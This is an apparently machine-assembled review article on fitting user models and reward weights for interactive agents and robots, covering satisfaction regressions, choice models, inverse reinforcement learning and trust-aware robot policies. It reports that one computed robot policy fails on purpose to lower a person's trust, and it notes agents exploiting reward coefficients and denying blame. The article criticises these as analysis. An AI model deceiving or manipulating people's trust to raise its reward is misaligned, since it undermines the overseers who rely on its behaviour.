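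Slow replies cause a milder version of the same problem, since a person who answers after an hour appears to have quit if the cut-off is ten minutes. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), a study of conversations between AI agents, handles this by estimating separately whether a reply comes and, if so, how long it takes.

Differences between people also distort the hazard over time. In *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022), a user who doesn't like a recommendation leaves with a probability that depends on the type of user and the kind of item. Suppose that half of users leave with probability 30% at each question and half with probability 2%. The overall rate is 16% at the first question, 13.7% at the second and 11.5% at the third. The rate falls because the impatient people tend to leave sooner, but with a model that ignores user types, we would wrongly conclude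 that people get used to questions.

Participants in the image-request study by Pranav M R and colleagues, 76 in all, could decide when to stop, which gives the kind of data needed for a quit model. Fixed-length experiments don't provide this data because participants have to finish the conversation to be paid.

### Weights from satisfaction surveys

The penalty for asking a question is a weight in the reward, and not every weight is worth estimating. Pranav M R and colleagues scored their assistant twice, once weighting each missing detail by its importance and once weighting all details equally. The scores correlated at 0.985 or above and ranked every evaluation identically, so more accurate importance weights would have made little difference.

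When a weight does matter, the oldest approach is to regress satisfaction on what happened in the conversation. In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed this for telephone systems that people speak to. Performance is

α × N(κ) − *w*₁ × N(*c*₁) − *w*₂ × N(*c*₂) − …

Here κ is task success corrected for chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Each *c* is a cost, such as the number of utterances, and N subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation to put κ and the costs on one scale. The weights come from a linear regression of users' satisfaction ratings on κ and the costs, so the method needs a log and a completed survey for each conversation.

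They illustrated it with invented data from 16 users of two train-timetable agents. Agent A checks every detail explicitly and succeeds more often (κ of 0.83 against 0.66), but its conversations contain 27 repair utterances on average, compared with about 10 for Agent B. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, so B scores 0.44 and A scores −0.44. On these figures, A would score higher only if success had at least 2.8 times the weight of repairs. In raw units, one repair lowers the score as much as losing about 0.055 of κ. The annotator study by Zhang and colleagues could not provide this kind of conversion between effort and success.

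Walker (2011), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used the method on real people and then trained an agent with the result. ELVIS read out users' email over the phone. While collecting data it chose at random between strategies, such as leading the conversation or letting the user lead, so its log was free of the selection described above. From 219 conversations with 73 people, the regression gave

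0.27 × perceived success + 0.54 × recognition score − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

A rejection is a turn in which ELVIS said that it hadn't understood. The recognition score already includes rejections, so the last term describes only the association that is left once recognition is held fixed. It doesn't show that people enjoy rejections. Regression weights usually fail as rewards in this way, because they describe which things occur together in the data. When two measures overlap, the regression may divide the credit between them in ways that make no sense as a reward. An agent that could choose when to reject an utterance might learn to exploit the +0.15 coefficient. The timetable regression dropped the number of utterances because it correlated at 0.91 with repairs, so its absence doesn't show that users are indifferent to length.

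The equation explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction, and about as much in conversations not used to fit it. Walker then used it as the reward. The trained version of ELVIS led the conversation and read out the first matching message without being told to. Six new users rated it higher than earlier users had rated the exploratory version, which chose strategies at random (p = 0.047). That is encouraging, but no policy was trained on hand-set weights, so the study can't show whether fitting the weights changed which policy was optimal.

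Walker and colleagues warned against applying a fitted equation to other agents or tasks. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) adds that the framework can predict ratings but cannot distinguish between groups of users. The survey data also underrepresent people who hang up in annoyance, because they rarely fill in the form.

### Weights from choices

Choices avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides what people choose between. The standard model says that people usually pick the better option and do so more reliably when the difference is large:

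P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

The rationality parameter β measures how consistently people choose the option with the higher reward *r*. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they nearly always choose the higher-reward option. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains that the formula follows if people add a random error to the value of each option and choose the larger total, with the errors drawn from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution.

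For a worked case with invented numbers, let people choose between an assistant that never asks and is right 80% of the time, and one that asks a question and is right 90% of the time. Suppose 62% choose the one that asks. When it is right 95% of the time, 73% choose it. The log-odds of those shares are about 0.5 and 1.0, so

β × (0.10 − *c*) = 0.5
β × (0.15 − *c*) = 1.0

The solution is β = 10 and *c* = 0.05. Two comparisons were enough to find the penalty for a question because people had to weigh fewer questions against a higher chance of success.

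However, the answer depends on fixing the value of a completed task at 1. If a completed task is worth 10, then β = 1 and *c* = 0.5 fit the same choices equally well. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, the likelihood of the data depends only on the product of β and the difference in reward, so no number of choices can separate the two. This is harmless if the whole reward comes from one fit, since *c* is 5% of the value of a completed task either way. But if someone copies the 0.5 into a reward where a completed task is worth 1, the assistant will never ask.

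### Fitting the rationality parameter

β also decides how seriously to take each choice, and researchers commonly left it at 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it is worth estimating. The setting was a grid of coloured squares, in which the reward depends on the colours a robot passes over. A person can convey the reward by steering the robot, by comparing two routes or by stopping the robot partway.

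The person first gave feedback as if a known reward were their own, and β was calibrated to the value that made that feedback most likely. Calibration used four randomly chosen rewards with five queries each. The person then answered five queries about a reward hidden from the robot, and the robot inferred it using the fitted β. Performance was measured by regret, the reward lost by optimising the inferred reward instead of the true one.

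With simulated people who followed the choice model, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the default when feedback was very noisy, and did almost as well as the true β. Other simulated people had systematic biases that the choice model leaves out. Fitting β still reduced regret for those who were short-sighted or cared mostly about the most intense moment of a route, but it didn't help with those who were too optimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than a model of the actual bias.

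Seven real people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards, with four rewards used to calibrate β for the fifth. The steering controls were deliberately slippery. Fitting β reduced regret when the robot learned from demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. A grid task with seven people is weak evidence about conversations, but it suggests that β depends on both the person and the interface, so a value measured with one kind of feedback shouldn't be reused for another.

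If β has to be guessed, Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low. Suppose someone picks the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 1. At β = 1, the model gives that mistake a probability of 27%. At β = 10, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so the robot will infer almost any other reward rather than treat the choice as a mistake. A low β only makes the robot draw conclusions more slowly. But in one simulation with several kinds of feedback, the default β was too low for comparisons, and the robot asked for less useful feedback as a result.

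A known reward is hard to arrange. A researcher can pay participants 1 dollar per completed task and deduct 5 cents per question, but participants will still find questions annoying for other reasons, and that annoyance will affect the estimate of β.

Later work tries to avoid the calibration stage. Shejole and colleagues estimate the rewards and a separate β for each person at the same time, which they can do because many people compare the same items. They normalise the rewards to fix the scale. Their β runs from 1 for an ideal judge through 0 for someone who clicks at random to −1 for an "adversarial" worker who reliably picks the worse option. This helps catch spammers, but it is less suited to measuring how much users mind being asked questions. The method assumes that everyone has the same rewards, so a user who likes being consulted would look adversarial among users who don't.

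*PEBS* (2026) notes that a single reward fitted to everyone's judgments matches the average rater but perhaps no actual rater. It instead uses partial pooling, which gives each person their own calibration and pulls it towards the group's to keep it stable when there is little data.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) let β vary from one judgment to the next. A language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias affected the judgment, and β falls as that probability rises, so suspect judgments count for less. Models trained this way chose biased answers less often, even when biased judgments outnumbered sound ones by three to one. But the biased judgments were constructed from test questions with known or designated best answers, and there are no such answers for impatience. Someone has to decide whether a person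 who refuses to answer a 10-second question is making a mistake or expressing a preference before the method can be used.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human Irrationality* that applying the standard choice model to people who were irrational in some other way made the inferred reward far less accurate than the irrationality itself did. In their example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see the large one further off. Under the standard model, this choice implies that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

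### Inferring a reward from whole conversations

The same idea extends from single choices to everything a user does. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. In one common version,

P(conversation) is proportional to exp(θ₁ × φ₁ + θ₂ × φ₂ + …)

where each φ is a feature total, such as the number of questions the user answered, and each θ is the weight to be estimated. The method needs only logs, without ratings or surveys, but it has to assume a good deal about what people are trying to do.

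*Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) states those assumptions explicitly: users keep using the system if they get value from it, try to maximise that value, and all value roughly the same things. The researchers tested the approach on simulated systems with 64 states. They inferred the reward from 15,000 simulated sessions, improved the system, let the users adapt and repeated these steps. The table gives the system's value to its users, first when the reward was known and then when it had to be inferred.

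| Possible next states per user action | Start | Reward known | Inferred, ideal users | Inferred, 60% of sessions contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.98 | 4.21 | 4.04 | 3.41 |
| 32 | 1.50 | 4.21 | 2.45 | 1.92 |

In a contrary session, the user tends to do the opposite of what would serve them. Inference from ideal users captured 92% of the available improvement with 8 possible next states, but only 35% with 32. These conditions were favourable, since the simulated users obeyed most of the assumptions.

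Real users often violate the assumption that continuing means satisfaction. Someone stuck in a loop of misunderstandings keeps talking because the task isn't finished, and someone who gets the right answer at once says nothing more. If an assistant asks questions, the assumption would also imply that users enjoy answering them.

### What more data cannot settle

Behaviour leaves several things undetermined, including the split between β and the scale of the reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions are harmless with unlimited data. If people follow the standard choice model, a wrong β still gives a reward that ranks all policies correctly. If people deviate from the model but still choose the best action most often, the inferred reward at least has the right optimal policies.

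Ghosal and colleagues did find that a wrong β caused real damage, but their robot had only five answers to learn from. With so few answers, β determines how much one mistaken answer can mislead the robot, and this effect shrinks as answers accumulate.

Two other errors persist. One is a wrong discount factor, the number that a reward's value is multiplied by for each step of delay. Suppose a person is just willing to answer a question that will improve their chance of success by 20 percentage points, three turns from now. If success is worth 1 and they don't discount, the burden of answering must be 0.20. If their discount factor is 0.63 per turn, the burden is 0.20 × 0.63³ = 0.05. Both values fit the same behaviour, but the switching value can easily lie between them.

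The other error is a wrong transition model, which means misjudging what people expect to happen next. A person who believes that assistants ignore their answers won't bother to reply, and a designer who doesn't know about that belief will conclude that replying is a heavy burden. Skalse and Abate proved that, for nearly all natural models of behaviour, either error can give the inferred reward the wrong optimal policies, however much data there is. They add that a nearly correct discount factor presumably gives a nearly correct ordering of policies, and that their result can fail if the possible rewards are restricted enough.

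They also show that a reward learned in one environment may not carry over to another, even if every assumption is correct. In the ask-or-act example, suppose people have only ever used an assistant that guesses and is right 80% of the time, and the designer sees only how readily they use it. The designer can infer the average value of a guess, say 0.80, but not the separate values of right and wrong results. A right result could be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, or a right result could be worth 0.84 and a wrong one 0.64, since both pairs average 0.80. Now suppose a new assistant asks first and is always right. With the first pair of values, asking scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, which is better than guessing. With the second, it scores 0.84 − 0.05 = 0.79, which is slightly worse. Both pairs fit the old logs equally well, so the designer needs data in which the success rate varies.

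### How far a small error can spread

Every model of people is a little wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that they can cause large errors, but that the errors stay small under certain assumptions.

The negative result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset and any assumed model of the person, there is a true pattern of behaviour that is arbitrarily close to the model and makes the observed actions its most likely ones, but for which the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible. In one such pattern, people whose reward parameter is below 0.001 have a very slight extra tendency to choose exactly the action in the dataset. This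 barely changes their overall behaviour, but to someone who knows about the tendency, that action is almost conclusive evidence that the parameter is below 0.001. A designer using the standard model doesn't know about the tendency, so they miss this evidence.

Real people are unlikely to have habits that match the dataset so precisely. The good result rules them out by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, so that it curves downwards everywhere. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as a parameter increases, it can't become attractive again later. Then

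expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / *k*) × average divergence between model and person

where *k* measures how strong the curvature is, and divergence measures how differently the two distribute their probability over actions. Halving the divergence halves the bound. The assumption is reasonable for many simple choices, though Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem in which it fails.

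They derive similar limits for short-sighted people and for people with false beliefs about what will happen next. These limits can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.95 and an assumed one of 0.99, the limit on the divergence is 320, which is too large to be useful.

The experimental results are more reassuring than the constants. The researchers collected play from 10 people in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a program to imitate them. They then moved the assumed model of the player step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation, and the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model got closer. They found no sign that a small modelling error caused a large reward error. However, the imitation program stood in for the "true" human, so the test leaves out any human behaviour the program failed to capture.

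Neither theorem determines whether the optimal policy changes, since that depends on how close the switching value is. Hong and colleagues measured error in the reward itself partly because, in some environments, a slight disagreement about rewards can cause a large loss of performance.

### Ratings, stated preferences and behaviour

The same person can give three different values for the penalty for a question, depending on how the researcher measures it. People usually give ratings at the end, when they know the outcome, and a good outcome makes an irritating question easier to forgive. Ratings also depend on what people believe happened. Walker used perceived success instead of checking the answers people wrote down, because earlier results had shown that it predicted satisfaction better.

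Stated preferences concern situations that people imagine. Someone choosing between two described assistants at a desk may accept a question that they would ignore on a crowded train. Behaviour shows how people respond on the train, but it mixes the annoyance of the question with habit, distraction and beliefs about whether answering will help, none of which is the true value. Behaviour is the obvious measure if the designer wants to predict who stays, but a person's momentary impatience is weaker evidence if the reward is meant to reflect what users would endorse on reflection.

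Combining the measures can count the same annoyance twice. In the running example with a 10% background rate, a question drives away an extra 8% of users. A designer might conclude that questions are more burdensome than assumed and raise the penalty for asking by 0.08, from 0.05 to 0.13. But the simulator already makes those users leave and scores their tasks as 0. The extra penalty lowers the value of asking to 0.82 − 0.13 = 0.69, below the 0.72 for acting, so the double counting makes the assistant stop asking.

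## Solving again with a model fitted to people

The designer can then use the estimates to work out the best policy again, replacing the assumed user model with the fitted one. The task, the reward and the solver (the program that searches for the best policy) stay the same, so any change in the best policy must come from the new user model.

The designer then compares the old policy with the new one, first under the fitted model and then with people. If the solver works, the new policy will score at least as well as the old one under the fitted model, because it is the best policy for that model. This would be true even if the model were badly wrong, so a higher score there is no evidence about real users. The size of the improvement is more useful, because the designer can check it against the results with people.

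In the ask-or-act example, the fitted leaving rates changed both scores, but asking remained the best policy.

That example only replaces numbers. A fitted model can also add a variable, such as how much the person trusts the agent, so that their behaviour depends on what has happened so far. Two robotics groups added trust to their models and tested the resulting policies on people.

### A robot that starts with the bottles

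In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) studied a robot arm that helps a person clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time. The person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object. The researchers set the rewards by hand.

| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
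|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They fitted two models of when people step in. In the trust-free model, a person has a fixed belief *b* about how likely the robot is to succeed with each kind of object, and

P(person lets the robot continue) = S(*b* × reward for success + (1 − *b*) × reward for failure)

where S(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. Someone who thinks the robot has a 90% chance with the glass lets it continue with probability S(0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9) = S(1.8), or 86%. At 60%, the probability falls to 14%.

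The trust-based model uses the same formula, but *b* depends on the person's current trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust then changes after every step:

new trust = slope × old trust + constant + random noise

The slope and the constant depend on what has just happened, such as a success with a bottle or a person intervening at the glass.

(Both models are versions of the standard choice model with the rationality parameter fixed at 1. Since a successful bottle is worth only 1, neither can predict that people step in at fewer than 27% of bottles, however much they trust the robot.)

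The data came from 231 people online, who watched videos of the robot reaching for objects, chose whether to intervene, and rated their trust in it after each step. They knew the rewards in advance. The robot cleared the objects in a random order in half of the trials and in one of several preset orders in the other half. It always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in another. Chen and colleagues removed nine records that were incomplete or came from inattentive participants, leaving 222. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and people with more trust intervened less, especially when the robot reached for the glass.

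The trust-based model fitted the choices slightly better, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40 (closer to zero is better). But it has at least three more parameters, and by a common rule of thumb each extra parameter should improve the log-likelihood by at least one point, so an improvement of 3.03 points is close to a tie.

The two models nevertheless give opposite policies. The trust-free policy takes the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-based policy starts with the bottles and leaves the glass until last.

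In the trust-free model, the order hardly matters. People are equally likely to step in at the glass no matter when the robot reaches for it, so without discounting, the expected total reward would be the same in any order. The only reason to take the glass first is the discount factor of 0.99 per step, which makes later rewards count slightly less. If nobody stepped in, taking the glass first would be worth 7.89 and taking the bottles first 7.79.

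The order can matter much more when the model includes trust. Suppose people let the robot take the glass 50% of the time at the start, but 80% of the time after watching it handle the other objects (these numbers are invented). Leaving the glass until last then raises the expected reward for the glass from 1.5 to 2.4. The bottles are good objects to start with because little is at stake, so people tend to let the robot continue even if they don't trust it yet.

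Chen and colleagues tested both policies with a robot that always succeeded. Among 201 people online, the trust-based policy earned a higher total reward (p = 0.006). People stepped in 54% less often at the can and 31% less often at the glass. In the laboratory, 20 people worked with a real arm, ten with each policy. The trust-based policy again earned a higher total reward (p = 0.004). Nobody stepped in at the can, and there were 71% fewer interventions at the glass. The laboratory sample is small, but the result agrees with the larger experiment.

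So the best policy changed, and people confirmed the improvement. The change came from the trust variable, because the researchers had fitted both models to the same data. Whatever fixed beliefs the trust-free model used, it could gain no more from reordering the objects than the small effect of the discount. However, average reported trust didn't differ significantly between the two policies. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, which would have raised trust in the robot that started with the glass whenever people let it continue.

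They also computed policies for a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so it is much better if the person steps in. In one version, the robot could also fail on purpose, and success with a bottle was worth only 0.3. Under the best policy, the robot reaches for the can first to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person doesn't step in, the robot fails on purpose with the bottles so that the person will trust it less and take over at the glass.

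In simulation this policy averaged −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. Chen and colleagues didn't test it with people, and I expect the reward to be a poor guide here.

 

The reward has no penalty for deception. Failing with all three bottles reduces the reward by at most 0.9, but a person who noticed the trick might refuse to work with the robot again. A more detailed user model gives the solver more ways to exploit omissions in the reward.

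### When a robot should ask for help

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) gave a robot a choice much like the one in the ask-or-act example. The robot collects objects from shelves in a virtual shop while a person supervises. For each object, it can try by itself or ask the person to steer the arm with a joystick. The person can also interrupt an attempt and take over. The reward is 3 for a success, 1 for a request for help, 0 for an interrupted attempt and −4 for a failure. The robot succeeds 97% of the time with easy objects and 75% with hard ones, which have obstacles in the way.

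The user model has a hidden state, trust, which is either high or low. The researchers chose the probabilities that best explained when people interrupted, given what had happened before. Thirty-nine students each worked through 71 objects with a robot that asked for help at random. The researchers excluded six students for inattention or failing to follow instructions. The remaining 33 sequences gave these estimates for hard objects.

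| Estimated probability | Trust is high | Trust is low |
|---|---|---|
| Person lets the robot try | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Trust is high after a success | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Trust is high after a failure | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Trust is high after a request for help | 1.00 | 0.13 |

With easy objects, people let the robot try at least 97% of the time, whatever their trust.

The estimates for low trust are imprecise because trust was usually high. Their standard errors range from 0.15 to 0.30 for hard objects. The estimated probability that a request for help restores trust is 0.13, with a standard error of 0.17, so the data are consistent with no effect.

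The best policy under this model never asks for help with easy objects. With hard ones, it asks unless the probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73.

A calculation for a single object gives the same threshold. If the person lets the robot try for a hard object, the expected reward is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25. Allowing for interruptions, trying is worth 0.94 × 1.25 = 1.175 when trust is high and 0.43 × 1.25 = 0.5375 when it is low. Asking is always worth 1. If *p* is the probability that trust is high, the two options tie when

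1.175 × *p* + 0.5375 × (1 − *p*) = 1

which gives *p* ≈ 0.73. Mangalindan and colleagues describe the requests partly as a way to build trust, but this match suggests that future trust has little effect on the rule. The robot asks mainly because a distrustful person would probably interrupt it now.

The rival policy came from a simpler model of the same data, in which people interrupt 18.5% of attempts at hard objects regardless of what happened earlier. Trying is then worth 0.815 × 1.25 = 1.02, just above the 1 for asking, so this robot never asks. Asking becomes the better choice if the interruption rate is above 20%. The participants saw roughly 660 attempts at hard objects, so the 95% interval for the rate is about 15.5% to 21.5%, and allowing for differences between people would widen it. The data are therefore too limited to determine whether a robot that ignores trust should always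 or never ask for help with hard objects.

Twenty new participants then worked with both robots, in random order. Among the 18 with usable data, the median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the one that never asked (p = 0.0007). Participants also reported more trust after working with the trust-aware robot. The added variable had again changed which policy was best, and the new policy did better with real people. But the experiment did not test a robot that always asks for help with hard objects. This is the obvious third policy to try because, under the simpler model, it scores almost the same as never asking.

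The 15-point gap is also much larger than the fitted model predicts. Even with constant high trust, trying earns only 1.175 − 1.02 ≈ 0.16 more per hard object than in the simpler model, or about 3 points over the 20 hard objects each person saw with each robot. Luck may explain part of the difference, since a failure scores 7 points less than a success. People may also have reacted to the robots more strongly than the model allows. The experiment therefore supports the policy more strongly than it supports the probabilities used to compute it.

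### What 16 people can show about repairing trust

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, used the same kind of model to study what a robot should say after a failure. Participants delivered medicine in a simulated hospital, either by sending a robot by itself or by driving it by hand. After a failed delivery, the robot gave a short explanation, a long explanation that included a remedy, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The researchers recruited 19 people, excluded three who weren't taking the task seriously and fitted the model to the other 16, who completed 60 trials each.

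| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The sample is too small to support the policy these estimates suggest, in which the robot denies responsibility when trust is high and gives a long explanation when it is low. Sixteen people with 60 trials each make 960 deliveries, and the robot fails a quarter of the time, so there were at most about 240 failures, even if nobody ever drove by hand. Split equally among four messages and two levels of trust, that is about 30 cases for each number in the table. With 30 cases, the difference between 0.10 and 0.04 is three recoveries against one. The difference between denial and apology when trust is high would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.4. Even that interval is optimistic,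 because the calculation treats trust as directly observed and repeated choices by the same person as independent.

The broader patterns are more believable. People sent the robot more often when the model estimated that their trust was high, and the model's estimates rose with the trust that people reported. The first pattern is partly built in, because the model infers trust from those same choices, but the second is a useful check on the estimates.

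Mangalindan and colleagues plan to compute a policy from the model and test it, but they have not yet shown that the policy changes. They advise against denials that falsely shift the blame. In their scoring, a successful robot delivery earns 50 points, a failed one loses 100 and driving by hand earns 30. At a 75% success rate, sending the robot earns an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, less than half the score for driving by hand. A policy that maximised this score would therefore try to reduce trust in the robot. Sending the robot scores higher than driving by hand only when the success rate is above about 87%, unless the reward also counts the time the robot saves.

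### Learning to cook with people

The robot studies added one variable to a small model, whereas Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) replaced the entire simulated partner in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. Both cooks receive a reward of 20 for each soup. The five kitchens pose different problems, such as narrow corridors or counters that separate the players.

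One agent trained by self-play, always partnered with a copy of itself. Another trained in a small population of AI agents, and a third trained with a model of human play. To build that model, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing and trained a neural network to predict each player's next action, a method called behaviour cloning. They had 12 to 17 recorded games per kitchen, and used half to make the training partner and the other half to make a separate "proxy human" for testing.

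The learning algorithm was the same throughout, but the training schedule differed slightly. In most kitchens, an agent trained only with the human model tended to let its partner do all the work, so Carroll and colleagues started it in self-play and gradually introduced the human model.

The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves and much worse with the proxy human. The agent trained with the human model did much better with the proxy, though usually not as well as an agent trained with the proxy itself. The policies also differed. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and waited there for a soup while its human partner filled the other. The agent trained with the human model learned to use both pots.

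The researchers then paired each of 60 people with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained one (p < 0.01). It scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the remaining two, where the human model was poor. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people, unlike the proxy, can learn to work around an awkward partner.

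This result depends partly on which games the analysis includes. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 broken or uncooperative games, including many in which people got in the agent's way or tested its limits. With these included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Some real users will also test an agent's limits, so the weaker result may be closer to how a deployed agent would perform.

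Here, fitting the partner's behaviour to people changed the best policy without an extra variable such as trust. Results with people confirmed the change, though less clearly than the simulations suggested.

A second experiment shows how planning with a fitted model can fail. In two kitchens, the researchers replaced the learning algorithm with a planner that searches for a nearly optimal sequence of actions. The planner did well when its model of the partner was the proxy itself. When it planned with the other human model and then played with the proxy, the pair often got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing. Both models came from the same group of people, but small differences between them were enough to spoil the plan. All the players chose their actions without randomness, which made loops harder to escape.

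### Varied partners instead of human data

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their main result. The human model behaved less predictably than a self-play agent, so training with it might help simply by exposing the agent being trained to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but later work made it look much more plausible.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then learned to cooperate with all 96 partners. The different starting points gave the partners different habits, and the saved versions gave them different levels of skill.

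In a test with 114 people, this agent, trained with a varied set of artificial partners, delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play or with a single model fitted to human play (p < 0.001), and people preferred it. The untrained and half-trained partners mattered most. Without them, average deliveries with a proxy human fell from 10.6 to 4.7. The human-data agent was at a slight disadvantage because its model was fitted to half of the five games recorded per kitchen, fewer than in the 2019 study.

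Strouse and colleagues point out that their method needs a known, fixed reward and may produce poor partners if people approach the task differently. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, so all the artificial partners make it. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent trained with them spoils it. Training partners from more random starting points wouldn't help, because they would all still be trying to maximise the same reward.

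Other researchers tried to make the artificial partners more varied. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, which trains partners to develop different conventions. In the paper's user study, CoMeDi was the only method to beat participants' average score with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches directly, with 80 people and two kitchens. The second kitchen offers a choice between onion and tomato soup. The paper's own method, GAMMA, learns a range of playing styles from recorded games, which can come from artificial agents, people or both, and generates new partners from that range.

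| How the agent trained | Human data | Onion kitchen | Onion and tomato kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| CoMeDi | No | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA, from the Maximum Entropy partners | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Behaviour-cloned partner | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA, from the same partners and human play | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

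(Maximum Entropy Population is another way to make artificial partners behave differently from one another.)

In the onion kitchen, CoMeDi and Maximum Entropy Population both beat the agent trained with a behaviour-cloned human. With tomatoes available, that agent beat all three older methods that use no human data. CoMeDi's partners never learned to use tomatoes. The ranking therefore depends on whether the artificial partners' behaviour happens to cover what people do, and covering it is harder when the game can reasonably be played in more ways.

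The two GAMMA rows are the fairest test of human data because they use the same method and artificial partners. Adding human play raised the score by 10 points in the onion kitchen (standard error about 3.6). It added 4.8 points in the other kitchen (standard error about 4.1), which could be chance. Human data seems to help, but the choice of artificial partners made a much bigger difference in these kitchens.

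Researchers are still improving agents that train without human data. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that agents trained with deliberately imperfect partners did well with 40 people, although scores were generally lower with people than between AI agents. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners. In a test with 73 people, their agent scored higher than five others in two kitchens that were not used in its training. None of the six agents trained on human play, so the study doesn't show whether human data would still help.

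Human data can also shape the agent's own behaviour instead of its model of the partner. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 encounters in a game where a pedestrian and a driver each try to cross a junction first. By comparing good encounters with bad ones, they derived three principles: make the outcome predictable, have one side yield when the other claims priority, and respect whoever has the advantage. They put these principles into a language model's instructions and trained a small, fast program to copy its decisions.

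When this program played with people, the combined score was nearly four times that of a version without the principles, and 43% higher than when two people played together. But it was only 12% higher than with a version that was simply told to put avoiding collisions first. That instruction requires no data about people, so most of the gain over the original agent was available without calibration.

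## Checking the form of the user model as well as its numbers

The trust-aware robots did better because their user models let behaviour depend on an additional variable, the user's trust. A user model that leaves out an important variable can match a measured average exactly and still lead to the wrong policy.

In the ask-or-act example, if the simulator has 18% of users leave after a question, acting at once scores 0.80 and asking scores 0.77. But suppose the old assistant asked half of its questions straight away and half after the user had spent several turns explaining. If 6% of users leave after an early question and 30% after a late one, the average is still 18%, but an early question scores 1 − 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.89 and a late one scores 0.65. The best policy is then to ask early, and an assistant that never asks scores 0.09 less per request.

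Collecting more data to estimate the average wouldn't help, since 18% is already correct. The fault is in the form of the user model, meaning which factors can affect a user's behaviour. In this simulator, the timing of the question can't affect whether a user leaves.

### When people take over from a robot

Robots that learn from human corrections provide a real example. A person watches the robot practise and takes control when it needs help. These sessions are slow, so researchers often develop learning algorithms with a simulated supervisor, a program that decides when to take over and what to do next. One common version takes over when the robot's action is much worse than the best one available.

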